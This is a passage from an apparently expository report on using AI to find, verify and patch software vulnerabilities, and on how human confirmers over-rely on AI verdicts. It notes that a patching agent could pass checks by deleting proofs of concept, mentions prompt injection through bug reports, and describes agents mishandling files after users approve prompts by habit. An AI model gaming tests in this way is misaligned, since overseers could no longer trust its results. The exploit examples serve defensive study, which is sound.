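How much loss is acceptable depends on how many of the candidates are real. In Moutesidis's runs with the full design, more than half were real, and the framework rejected about three false candidates for every real one it lost. That trade is worthwhile only if missing a real weakness does less harm than three wasted investigations, which is hard to believe of an account takeover. If the framework rejected candidates at the same rates from 10,000 scanner alerts, 100 of them real, it would remove about 2,240 false alerts and lose about six real weaknesses, sparing more than 350 investigations for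 each weakness lost. But about 7,660 false alerts would remain, and only 1.2% of the alerts left would be real.

Using a better model as the proposer may help more than adding a verifier. Duarte and colleagues replaced MiniMax-2.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 on the Python injection tests. Their tool then flagged 14% of safe programs, down from 42%, and detected 95% of vulnerable programs, up from 85%. A verifier that can only reject candidates could not have raised the detection rate. The stronger model cost 6.2 times as much to run.

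## Checking the fixes that AI proposes

A language model can write the patch for a confirmed weakness, but checking a patch is harder than checking a finding. One working attack shows that a weakness is real, whereas a patch has to stop every attack that uses the weakness, including attacks nobody has tried, without breaking the rest of the program. Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair*, say that an effective security patch must fix the vulnerability, introduce no new bugs or vulnerabilities, and preserve the program's original functions.

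Human programmers don't always meet these conditions either. Li, Shezan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches are defective. About 7% of all security patches don't fully fix the vulnerability, and 5% introduce a new one.

### The usual gate

In the invented bookshop, suppose a developer has confirmed that the sort option on the search page allows SQL injection. The proof of concept puts the database command SLEEP(5) in the sort option, which makes the page load five seconds late. A language model proposes a patch, and the tool then puts it through a series of checks, often called a gate:

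1. The tool runs the proof of concept on the original code, where it must cause the delay, and on the patched code, where it must not.
2. It runs the shop's existing tests, which should all still pass.
3. It runs the scanner again to see whether the old warning has gone and whether any new ones have appeared.
4. It opens a pull request for a developer to review. The tool has no permission to merge it.

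The run on the original code guards against mistaking a broken test setup for a working fix, since both would produce no delay. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a prototype that adds a run with the patch removed, in which the proof has to work again. All 23 patches in its trial passed. The researchers don't treat this as a measure of correctness, and they took the results from the agent's own transcript instead of rerunning the proofs.

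Suppose the model's patch rejects any sort option that contains the word SLEEP. The proof of concept stops working and the shop's tests pass, but an attacker can switch to BENCHMARK, which delays the database by repeating a calculation millions of times. The scanner would probably still report the line, because the visitor's text still reaches the database command, and that warning should make the developer suspicious of the patch.

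A better patch accepts only the values "price", "title" and "author". The scanner might report this patch too, since scanners can miss the check that makes code safe. A remaining warning is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove the patch is bad. If the model omits "author" from the list, the patch fixes the vulnerability but breaks a feature, and the gate will catch this only if one of the shop's tests sorts by author.

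### A fix that stayed incomplete for nine years

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a real, human-written fix of this kind. The library plexus-utils, part of the software around the Java build tool Maven, unpacks archives into a folder. A malicious archive could contain a file named "../escape.txt", where ".." means "go up one folder", and the library would write that file outside the intended folder.

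In 2016 the project added a check that the file's full path starts with the path of the intended folder. If that folder is /tmp/x/target, the check gives these results:

| Name in the archive | Where the file would go | Starts with /tmp/x/target? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes.txt | /tmp/x/target/notes.txt | yes | allowed, correctly |
| ../escape.txt | /tmp/x/escape.txt | no | blocked, correctly |
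| ../target_EVIL/f | /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f | yes | allowed, wrongly |

The 2016 patch checked only whether a file's path started with the same characters as the folder's path, so it treated the neighbouring folder "target_EVIL" as part of "target". More than nine years later, the project added a slash after the folder name in the comparison. This excludes /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f, which does not start with /tmp/x/target/. Rerunning the original attack would not have exposed the gap, because the 2016 patch stopped that attack.

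P2Patch looks for such gaps by attacking each patch. One agent writes a proof of concept, and another writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then attacks the patched program, looking for another way to exploit the same weakness. If it succeeds, the patch must block the new proof as well as the earlier ones. Conventional code runs the proofs and decides the results. It also undoes any changes that the attacking agent makes to the program or the patching agent makes to the proofs, since the patching agent could otherwise pass by deleting a proof. If a run times out or the program doesn't build, the result is inconclusive and doesn't count in the patch's favor.

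Iranmanesh and colleagues tested this on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In 41 of the 101 runs (41%), the attacking agent got past a patch that had already stopped the original attack. It kept finding gaps in further rounds, and 15 of the 41 patches that the patching agent had to strengthen failed again in the next round. The tool rejects exact repeats of an earlier attack but doesn't check whether a new one differs in substance, so 41% may somewhat overstate the share of patches that had a separate gap.

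### How often patches that pass turn out to be wrong

Three other groups of researchers took patches that had stopped the supplied attack and checked them in stricter ways.

Team Atlanta, which had won the AI Cyber Challenge, relied on human review to check AI-written patches in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). The team gave 63 crashes from the competition's final to ten combinations of coding agent and model. For each crash, the agent had three attempts to write a patch that compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash. The researchers then read all 630 patches and found 145 that had passed every automatic check but were wrong. The most common problem, found in 55 cases, was a change to the program's normal behaviour. In 38 cases, the patch suppressed the crash without correcting its cause, for example by enlarging a block of memory instead of fixing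 the miscalculation that overran it. In 28, the patch added the right kind of check but made it too weak.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, checked AI patches with tests written by the projects' own developers. They collected 112 past bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects, choosing only bugs where the developers had added or changed a test along with their fix. The AI agents never saw these tests. One bug was in PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two limits and crashed when one limit was a number and the other an empty list. A patch that rejects such mixed input stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests, but it fails the developers' new test because it also rejects a number paired with the text "0", which PHP is supposed to accept.

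Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the stricter check in *PatchBench* for 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. For each one, they generated more inputs that caused the same crash, typically a few dozen, as well as harmless inputs. A patch had to stop all the crashes, produce the same output on the harmless inputs as a reference fix that the researchers had checked by hand, and pass the project's tests.

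They give an example of what this can catch, from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into an array. A wrong number in the compiler sometimes left exactly 15 arguments unpacked, and the part of mruby that runs the program then crashed because it expected an array. An agent added a check where the crash occurred. This stopped the reported crash, but similar calls could still cause one, and if the first argument was an array, mruby silently used its contents in place of the real arguments.

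The table shows the results for the best agents in these three studies, along with the P2Patch result.

| Study | Model | Patches that passed the basic check | Share of those that failed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | best of ten combinations | not given exactly | about 20% |
| Le, Shi and Xing | Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 of 112 | 33% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 207 of 213 | 39% |
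| Iranmanesh and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 of 101 | 41% |

Among Team Atlanta's weaker combinations, the share was as high as 40%. The studies' results differ partly because their samples do. Team Atlanta's crashes covered a broad range, while Shen and colleagues deliberately chose vulnerabilities whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent that simply adds a check where the program crashed will do worse on those vulnerabilities than on typical ones.

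A strict check can also reject a good patch. In one of Le, Shi and Xing's trial runs, an agent correctly fixed a flaw in the web framework Fiber and updated a test in the same file that the developers' new test would change. The evaluation software couldn't combine the two edits and recorded a failure. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the developers' tests. Incomplete patches can also pass. Shen and colleagues reviewed the Codex patches that had passed all their checks and found that 7.1% left part of the flaw's cause in place.

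A project's existing tests seem to catch few wrong patches. In Le, Shi and Xing's experiment, about 95% of the patches by Claude Opus 4.7 passed the older tests, but only 61% passed the developers' new ones. This makes sense, because if the older tests had covered the faulty behaviour well, the developers would probably have found the bug earlier.

Newer models write better patches. Among Le, Shi and Xing's patches, the share that stopped the attack but failed the developers' test fell from 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 33% with Opus 4.7. On Team Atlanta's crashes, about 62% of the passing patches from Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet were correct in 2025, and the best combination reached about 80% by February 2026. Stronger models have come out since. Spending more on the same model helps much less. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit for Codex from $5 to $25 per vulnerability, the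 share it solved rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

### 26% or 86%?

Much lower success rates appeared in August 2026, in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*. 1Password, which makes a password manager, chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software including Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. A complete fix for any of them required changes to several files, functions or paths through the code. ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts per vulnerability, for a total of 6,480. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix, then sorted the remaining 6,080:

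| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability without materially changing the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

These are averages, and results varied greatly between the six vulnerabilities. More than a third of the patches in the top two rows were also fragile, because they blocked the way to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI to Java programs, an attacker could make the software evaluate text as code. The models' patches often neutralised certain characters in the text, much as the bookshop patch blocks the word SLEEP. The correct fix was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one that can't run harmful code.

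Trail of Bits published a critical reply in September, which Wheeler (2026) summarises in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Some of 1Password's prompts specified the wrong fix or prohibited the agents from running tests, and the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. Excluding cases where the agent appeared to have used the official fix, Trail of Bits also found that 86% of patches (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the supplied exploit.

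Both percentages can be right because they measure different things. The 86% is the share of patches that stop one known attack. The 26.0% is the share that remove the weakness completely, add no new one and leave the program's behaviour intact. The bookshop patch that blocks SLEEP would succeed by the first measure but fail by the second. According to Wheeler, Trail of Bits makes the same point and considers 86% far too high an estimate of full repairs. The percentages also cover different sets of patches, since 3,067 is about half of the 6,080 that 1Password sorted.

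PatchBench applied both measures to the same 11 agents on the same tasks. On average, 83.1% of patches stopped the supplied crash, but only 45.3% passed all the checks. A wide gap is therefore to be expected even without faults in 1Password's prompts.

The prompts could still have lowered the 26.0%. 1Password deliberately put wrong information in some of them, because developers often have to work from inaccurate reports. By its account, the models succeeded 31% of the time when given only vetted, correct information and 15% when given wrong information about the cause or the fix. If so, misleading prompts explain only a small part of the low average. But flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes the original paper as reporting a 65.0% fix rate with correct guidance. That would make the prompts far more important. The 31% and 65.0% may cover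 different prompts or outcomes. 1Password now says that the constraints it chose may have limited what the tools could do, and that a useful next question is whether stronger verification would change the results.

The grading was also unreliable. According to flyingpenguin, the two models under test also graded the patches, and their grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. The graders treated each project's official fix as the right answer, but the official fix for the Linux vulnerability contained a small counting error, which the kernel developers corrected in their next change. Of 783 AI patches for that vulnerability, 248 contained the same error, and the graders flagged it in 24 of those. Missed errors make patches look better than they are, so the 26.0% could be too high. The grading problem is specific and serious, but the post's accusation of deliberate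 disinformation goes well beyond this evidence.

So neither percentage is a good estimate of how often a careful developer with a current model would get a complete fix for a complex vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities are also simpler than these six. Wheeler advises developers not to assume that AI can fix every vulnerability correctly, but he considers it especially good at fixes to one line or a few neighbouring lines, once someone has told it what to fix. The fix for the bookshop's sort option would be of this kind.

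### Stronger checks before a person reviews the patch

Attacking the patch again seems the most promising addition to the usual checks. Iranmanesh and colleagues measured the benefit using attacks that people wrote in advance and the agents never saw. Patches from a single attempt blocked an average of 78.1% of the attacks that the official fix blocks, and patches from P2Patch blocked 84.7%. For 40 of the vulnerabilities, the researchers also had attacks that get past the official fix. P2Patch's patches blocked 62.5% of those, compared with 42.1% for single-attempt patches. Most of the improvement came from the repeated attacks, and less came from starting with a working proof.

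P2Patch did better on 17 vulnerabilities, worse on 3 and the same on 81 when tested against the attacks that the official fix blocks. It cost $2.09 per vulnerability instead of $0.45, which is cheap if it keeps even an occasional bad patch from reaching a reviewer.

A tool can also generate several patches and choose one. Team Atlanta had a model compare patches from different agents, all of which had passed the automatic checks, and pick the one most likely to be correct. This approach matched or beat the best single agent in almost every test, and three candidates were usually enough. The researchers think the comparison helps because a patch that only suppresses a crash looks worse next to one that corrects the cause.

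There is less evidence that adding a separate verifying agent helps. In *Agentic AI Framework for Web Vulnerability Detection, Mitigation and Patching*, Liu and Xie (2026) used separate agents to analyse the weakness, write the patch and verify it. This workflow repaired 78 of 230 vulnerabilities, compared with 73 for a single agent using the same model. The difference could be due to chance, and the workflow cost more. Liu and Xie consider the workflow valuable mainly for its records, which show a reviewer why the agents chose a patch and how they tested it.

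Comparing the program's output before and after a patch catches mistakes that the other checks miss. Shen and colleagues inspected 18 Codex patches that had passed every check except the output comparison, and all 18 were wrong. But they could compare each patch with a correct fix. A developer with a new vulnerability can only compare the patched program with the vulnerable one, and a correct fix sometimes has to change the output. In mruby, for example, the correct fix also changes the results of some calls that never crashed. The comparison can show which results have changed, but someone who knows what the program is supposed to do has to decide whether those changes are correct.

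## What the human confirmer decides, and how well

Judging a finding takes the same kind of knowledge as judging a patch. A test can show that a page on the invented bookshop's site makes the server fetch any web address a user enters, but the shop may have built the page to do that. The human confirmer still has four decisions to make after the automated checks.

| Decision | In the bookshop | What the person needs to see |
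|---|---|---|
| Is the weakness real? | Did the shop's server fetch the address, or did the agent's own machine? | the request, the server's log, the code version and every failed attempt |
| Does it matter in this system? | Can ordinary customers open the page, or only administrators? | who can reach the page, what they can already do, and which settings the attack needs |
| How serious is it? | Can the server reach customer data from there? | what the proof obtained, kept apart from what the model thinks might follow |
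| Should anyone report it, and to whom? | Is the fault in the shop's own code or in a library that other sites use? | the owner's policy on what counts as a vulnerability, and earlier reports of the same fault |

Failed attempts belong in the record because a proof that worked once in twenty tries may depend on timing or a quirk of the test setup. A person who sees only the successful run can't consider either possibility. The record should also contain the evidence against the finding, such as a permission check that the verifier found but treated as irrelevant. Otherwise, the confirmer would have to repeat the whole search to find that evidence, which most people won't do.

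A model's written explanation is a poor substitute for this record. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) points out that free-form reasoning has no fixed steps that a reader can check one at a time. For a use-after-free error, in which a program uses memory it has already freed, those steps would include the line that frees the memory and the line that uses it again. In one of the paper's examples, a second model acting as judge missed a mistake in the reasoning because an outdated code comment misled it. The paper notes that human experts can catch such mistakes but can't review explanations in large numbers.

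### Elastic's system for sorting reports

Elastic, the company behind the search software Elasticsearch, runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2026 it received more than 1,390 reports through the platform HackerOne, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, so 1,390 reports would take about 700 to 1,400 hours, or 27 to 53 hours a week. Most of that time goes to reports that Elastic closes as "informative" or "not applicable".

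Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes the system that the company built to reduce this work. It handles only the reports that HackerOne's own AI has marked for validation, and it has four steps:

1. Claude analyses the report in eight stages. It summarises the claim, judges whether the problem is a security issue, and asks who could realistically exploit it. It then checks that Elastic still supports the product, scores the severity, considers whether a test could reproduce the problem, makes a recommendation and looks for bias in its own analysis.
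2. In a separate adversarial review, Claude reads the original report and scores the severity itself before it sees the first analysis. It then agrees, adjusts particular points or disagrees. If it disagrees, the system stops and sends the report to an engineer, with both the analysis and the objections.
3. If the analysis recommends a test, the system installs the product on a temporary machine and follows the reporter's steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment that normally has no internet access.
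4. The system posts the analysis, the review and the test result as an internal comment. An engineer reads it and decides what to do.

The AI can't reply to the reporter or open a ticket for the product team, which limits the damage from any prompt injection in a report.

Much of the information in the system describes what Elastic does not consider a vulnerability. Several Elastic products fetch web addresses by design, so a report about this counts only if someone has bypassed a restriction or if a user without administrator rights can trigger a request they shouldn't be able to make. A single request that crashes a server by exhausting its memory is a valid bug, but flooding the server with thousands of requests is out of scope. About 40% of the denial-of-service reports Elastic receives describe such floods.

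The analysis also covers whether an attacker would gain anything new. If an attack requires administrator rights, and an administrator can already do the same damage through the normal menus, the report may describe a real bug that hardly matters. Early versions of the system were bad at this kind of judgment because, in more than 30% of analyses, they adopted the reporter's description without checking it.

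About 70% of reports are rejected at the analysis stage, before any sandbox test. Analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15 per report, and a sandbox test adds $0.80 to $4.90. The typical total is about $2, so all 1,390 reports would cost less than $3,000. About half of the sandbox tests confirm the finding. The others often fail because the reporter used an old version, or they show that the product was behaving as intended.

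### Why 85% agreement is not 85% accuracy

Elastic compared the system's recommendations with its engineers' past decisions on 764 reports. They agreed on 85%, leaving about 115 disagreements. Elastic doesn't say how many of these were valid reports that the system would have rejected and how many were invalid ones it would have accepted. It says only that the danger in these reports tends to depend on how a customer has configured the product.

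In an earlier test on a sample of 300 reports, five rounds of adjustment raised the system's agreement with engineers from 75% to 84% and its precision from 52% to 68%. Even after the adjustments, engineers had rejected about a third of the reports the system would have accepted. When Elastic then ran the system on its full history of more than 3,300 reports, it found that the system accepted too many reports of injection flaws and rejected too many of cross-site scripting.

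A system can also agree with engineers often and still be useless. If engineers had rejected 70% of the 764 reports, a program that rejected every report would agree with them 70% of the time and miss every real vulnerability.

The engineers' decisions are not a perfect standard either. According to Elastic, the biggest source of wrong decisions by both people and AI is being swayed by how a report describes a problem. The system also uses the engineers' record of accepting each type of report, and requires more evidence for types they usually rejected. This improved agreement with the engineers more than any other change. But if they had been wrongly dismissing one type of weakness for years, the system would repeat their mistake, and its agreement score would go up.

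Elastic writes that the remaining 15% of reports go straight to the people best able to judge them, but the system cannot identify those reports. It stops for an engineer when its reviewer disagrees with the analysis, and in some of the 115 cases the reviewer probably agreed with a wrong analysis. Elastic has been using the system on new reports for several weeks but has not yet published its accuracy on them, which it says is the number that matters.

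### Checking every report by hand

GitHub Security Lab, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software, also uses AI agents, but a researcher validates every finding before the team reports it. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, lab researcher Peter Stöckli explains that whoever validates a finding first checks that the bug is real, then decides whether it deserves a report. The team generally leaves out less serious findings.

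The agents help with the second decision by recording what a program is for before they look for faults in it. A library function that runs commands may be intended to do so. It is a vulnerability if running commands is an unintended side effect, and an attacker can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach the function.

Each report includes a proof of concept, and the researchers usually send the reports from their own accounts so that maintainers can ask a person about them. They also help write and test the fixes, which Stöckli believes contributes to the team's 95% fix rate. That rate suggests that few of the reports waste a maintainer's time, but it comes from the team itself and depends on the help with fixes and the choice of serious findings as well as the accuracy of the check. It also doesn't measure how many real vulnerabilities the researchers wrongly discarded.

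*Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2025) surveyed 60 security practitioners in 27 countries between March and May 2025. Of the 51 who used AI tools for vulnerability management, 80% said they treated the output as recommendations that a person still had to review. Another 14% said the tools supplemented their existing methods without directly affecting decisions, and 6% said they let AI make decisions with minimal oversight.

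The practitioners checked findings in very different ways. Some compared them with security standards, ran a second tool or had a colleague review every output. One placed limited trust in answers that made sense to them. Another tried to reproduce each weakness in a sandbox and called it a false positive if the attempt failed. That rule will discard a real weakness whenever the attempt fails because of a flaw in the test.

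Checking can take up much of the time that AI saves. One participant complained of "ghost results", findings about things that did not exist in the code. Another spent five hours testing a vulnerability that turned out not to be an issue, but said the same tool had cut the time for a patch from nine hours to twelve minutes. The participants were freelancers describing their own work, and may have overstated how carefully they check. Their complaints about accuracy concern the tools of early 2025.

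### What people do with a wrong verdict

Research on automation gives reasons to doubt Elastic's argument that, because a person reviews every report, the system's accuracy "affects efficiency, not safety". The argument would hold if engineers caught the system's mistakes as often as they would have reached the right answer without it.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished several ways people use automation badly. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting it, commonly because it raises too many false alarms, which they blamed partly on designers who ignore how rare the real event is. They also described designers who automate whatever they can without considering human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever work remains, and a human confirmer can easily end up with such a job.

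Researchers call the tendency to follow automated advice *automation bias*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it persists with AI tools, and its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Explanations don't reliably help. Liu and Gao, who found that models also defer to tools, cite research in which explanations made people rely on AI more. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. This is a good argument for giving the confirmer a proof of concept that runs with one command instead of a long written explanation of why the code is unsafe.

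Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this on 199 members of the public in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice.

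| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The AI helped participants overall, but its mistakes hurt their performance badly. Making people think first recovered some of that loss without lowering their overall performance. The three methods of doing this didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from the AI's mistakes, which may explain why few products use them.

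Elastic requires its AI reviewer to score a report before reading the analysis, but the engineer who makes the final decision works from a comment that already contains the system's recommendation.

### A randomized trial with security analysts

The best evidence about security professionals comes from research on phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords or install harmful software. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 analysts each classify 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and the emails the agent had flagged as malicious came first in their queue. A control group of 52 worked without AI. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order but didn't know an agent was involved.

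The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and substituted plausible explanations. Each queue contained one malicious email labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious. He told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were correct, which matched their queues.

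| What the analysts did | With the agent's verdict | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a malicious email that the agent called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Called an email malicious when the agent wrongly did so | 54% | 48% |
| Correctly cleared an email that the agent called harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Correctly caught an email that the agent called malicious | 88% | 82% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss the threat. The "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect, and the group with AI spent 53% more time on malicious emails, so these analysts weren't simply approving the agent's verdicts. Their deference was partly reasonable, since they knew a "not malicious" verdict was right 19 times out of 20.

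Suppose the agent clears 1,000 emails, 50 of which are threats. At these rates, analysts who don't see its verdicts would miss about 9 of the threats and flag about 330 harmless emails. Analysts who do see them would miss 23 threats but flag only about 130 harmless emails. A developer who treated the analyst as an independent second check would therefore expect about 9 missed threats, but there would be 23 if the analyst saw the verdicts.

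Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't review the emails that the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it. The product already works this way. That saves a lot of time, and Bono estimates that analysts using it find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But when the agent wrongly cleared malicious emails, analysts who saw its verdicts still caught 54% of them, and those would go unnoticed if nobody reviewed them.

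The trial has some weaknesses. Each analyst saw only one error of each kind, so the difference between 46% and 17% comes from roughly 26 people in one group and 9 in the other. The control group's emails were in random order, which could account for part of the difference. Bono also works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, although the result about missed threats is unfavorable to it.

The trial suggests that a vulnerability tool's rejections are more dangerous than its false alarms, because people check a claim of danger more carefully than an assurance of safety. Anyone who checks a random sample of rejected candidates, as Cloudflare could, should therefore not be told that the verifier rejected them.

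### Where reviewers look

AI can also affect which parts of the code a person reads. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in twelve small programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews of the programs. They wrote a third of the reviews without a starting point and a third starting from a review by ChatGPT. For the remaining third, the researchers gave them a list of every planted problem and presented the list as AI-generated.

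Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of its points on average. They saved no time and found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as developers working alone, even though ChatGPT had already pointed out 42% on average. They added four or five comments of their own per review, but these rarely concerned the planted problems. They also concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had mentioned. Together, their reviews covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the developers working alone.

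The experiment was about general code quality and used GPT-4, so a current model would point out more of the problems. The narrowed attention may matter more for a human confirmer, because the check that makes a finding false is often in another file. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the person has finished reviewing.

A reviewer's trust in AI can change what they look for. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, reviewers with more trust in AI expected fewer logical errors in AI-labeled code, so they paid more attention to readability and style, while those with less trust checked the logic. Since many vulnerabilities are logical errors, a trusting reviewer may read an AI-written fix carefully without looking for the errors that matter most to security.

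People don't always accept AI output without checking it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta in which showing AI-written patches to code reviewers made reviews take longer, because the reviewers felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared after Meta collapsed the patches so that reviewers had to click to read them. Meta was measuring time, so the extra checking looked like a problem, but for a security patch it could be the purpose of the review.

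An assistant can also supply evidence without a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested one that suggests background information to people judging intrusion alerts. With its help, non-experts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and took 24% less time, although in a few cases an analyst accepted a suggestion and made a worse decision. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a similar division of work in a security operations centre, the department that monitors an organisation for attacks. The assistant collects evidence from several systems and drafts a report, and the analyst decides. Leaving the draft's conclusion blank would probably help the analyst reach an independent one.

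In *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025), 12 developers sorted scanner alerts with and without an AI filter. The filter reduced the average time per alert from 42.3 to 29.1 seconds, which is very little time to judge an alert, and raised the developers' trust from 2.7 to 4.1 out of 5. Faster work and greater trust are not enough to show that such a tool is good, because they don't measure whether the developers sorted the alerts correctly.

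### Approval by habit

A person who has to approve the same kind of request many times a day may stop reading the requests. The clearest evidence comes from permission prompts, in which an AI agent asks to run a command or open a file. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button just to make them go away.

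*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information for the user to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any commands. Some reports involved both problems.

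These studies concern permissions, and confirming a vulnerability is slower and more deliberate. But the same thing could happen to someone with a long list of findings and a "confirm" button next to each. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver as easily as trust in the tool.

Time pressure can keep people from checking an AI's work even when they firmly intended to. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analysed 2,299 messages between an AI assistant and participants in a live hacking contest. Many teams had planned to work alongside the assistant but gave it whole tasks once the contest began.

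A tool can make approval by habit harder by asking for something the confirmer can't supply without examining the finding. Instead of offering a "confirm" button, it could ask who the attacker is and what they gain, much as Cloudflare requires of its AI hunters. The confirmer would have to write a sentence or two, and anyone who later audited the record could see if the answer was empty or copied.

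### Too many undecided cases

Many verifiers can leave a candidate undecided and pass it to a person. The verifier prompt in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), for instance, allows "uncertain" as well as true positive, false positive, fixed and duplicate.

Keeping unresolved warnings protects real weaknesses, but it can also make a verifier look better than it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes EVIDENT, a filter that keeps every scanner warning it can't resolve. Its test set contains 200 warnings about Android device drivers, of which 40 are real bugs. A filter that resolved nothing would retain all 40 and save a person no work, so a retention figure means little without the number of unresolved warnings.

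Each undecided case also leaves less time for the others. Suppose a team receives 1,390 reports in six months, as Elastic did, and has 200 hours for those its automated checks can't decide.

| Share of reports undecided | Number of cases | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 209 | 57 minutes |
| 30% | 417 | 29 minutes |
| 50% | 695 | 17 minutes |

Elastic's engineers need 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, and undecided cases are likely to be harder because the automated checks have already failed to settle them. If half the reports were undecided, the person would have little more than 15 minutes for each. A pile of undecided findings is also large, uneven in quality and missing context. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) cites field studies in which alerts with these three problems led to fatigue and worse decisions by analysts.

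The verifier can help people settle these cases faster by naming the missing fact, as OpenAI's example does with its proof gaps. If the verifier reports only "uncertain", the person has to start from the beginning, but a colleague who works on the login service might answer a specific question about it in a minute. If nobody has time to answer, the finding should stay open.

A team can also measure its own confirmers using Bono's method. It would add a few findings with known answers and deliberately wrong AI verdicts to the normal queue, then check how many of the wrong verdicts reviewers caught and whether they caught fewer as the queue grew. Few such measurements exist. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how people review AI-written code, lists reviewers' automation bias and fatigue among the questions that still need controlled experiments and field studies.

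## What reaches software maintainers after checking

A confirmed weakness in someone else's software still has to be reported to the project's maintainers, who usually check it again before they change anything. In 2026 several organisations ran large-scale AI scans of open-source software and published at least some figures on what happened to the findings, from first candidates to final fixes.

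### From raw candidates to fixes

Anthropic runs the largest of these scans, using Mythos and other Claude models to search open-source projects, and publishes the counts on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot by GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its parent company Microsoft. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) covers the first week of a joint project with OpenAI, in which engineers use OpenAI's models to find bugs and then help the maintainers fix them. Baxevanis (2026), in *The triage is the product*, explains how the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, runs AI agents on the code the network depends on. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) mentions a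 smaller study of networking software, in which the security company Forescout includes the hours spent on checking.

| Scan | Raw candidates | Checked, and by whom | Sent to maintainers | Accepted or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, up to November 2, 2026 | 37,966 | 6,376, by six outside firms, which confirmed 6,009 | 5,087, including 3,225 without the firms' check | 629 patched |
| GitHub and Microsoft, up to November 15, 2026 | thousands | number not given; seven Microsoft researchers | 99 | 55 fixed, 14 of them in a release |
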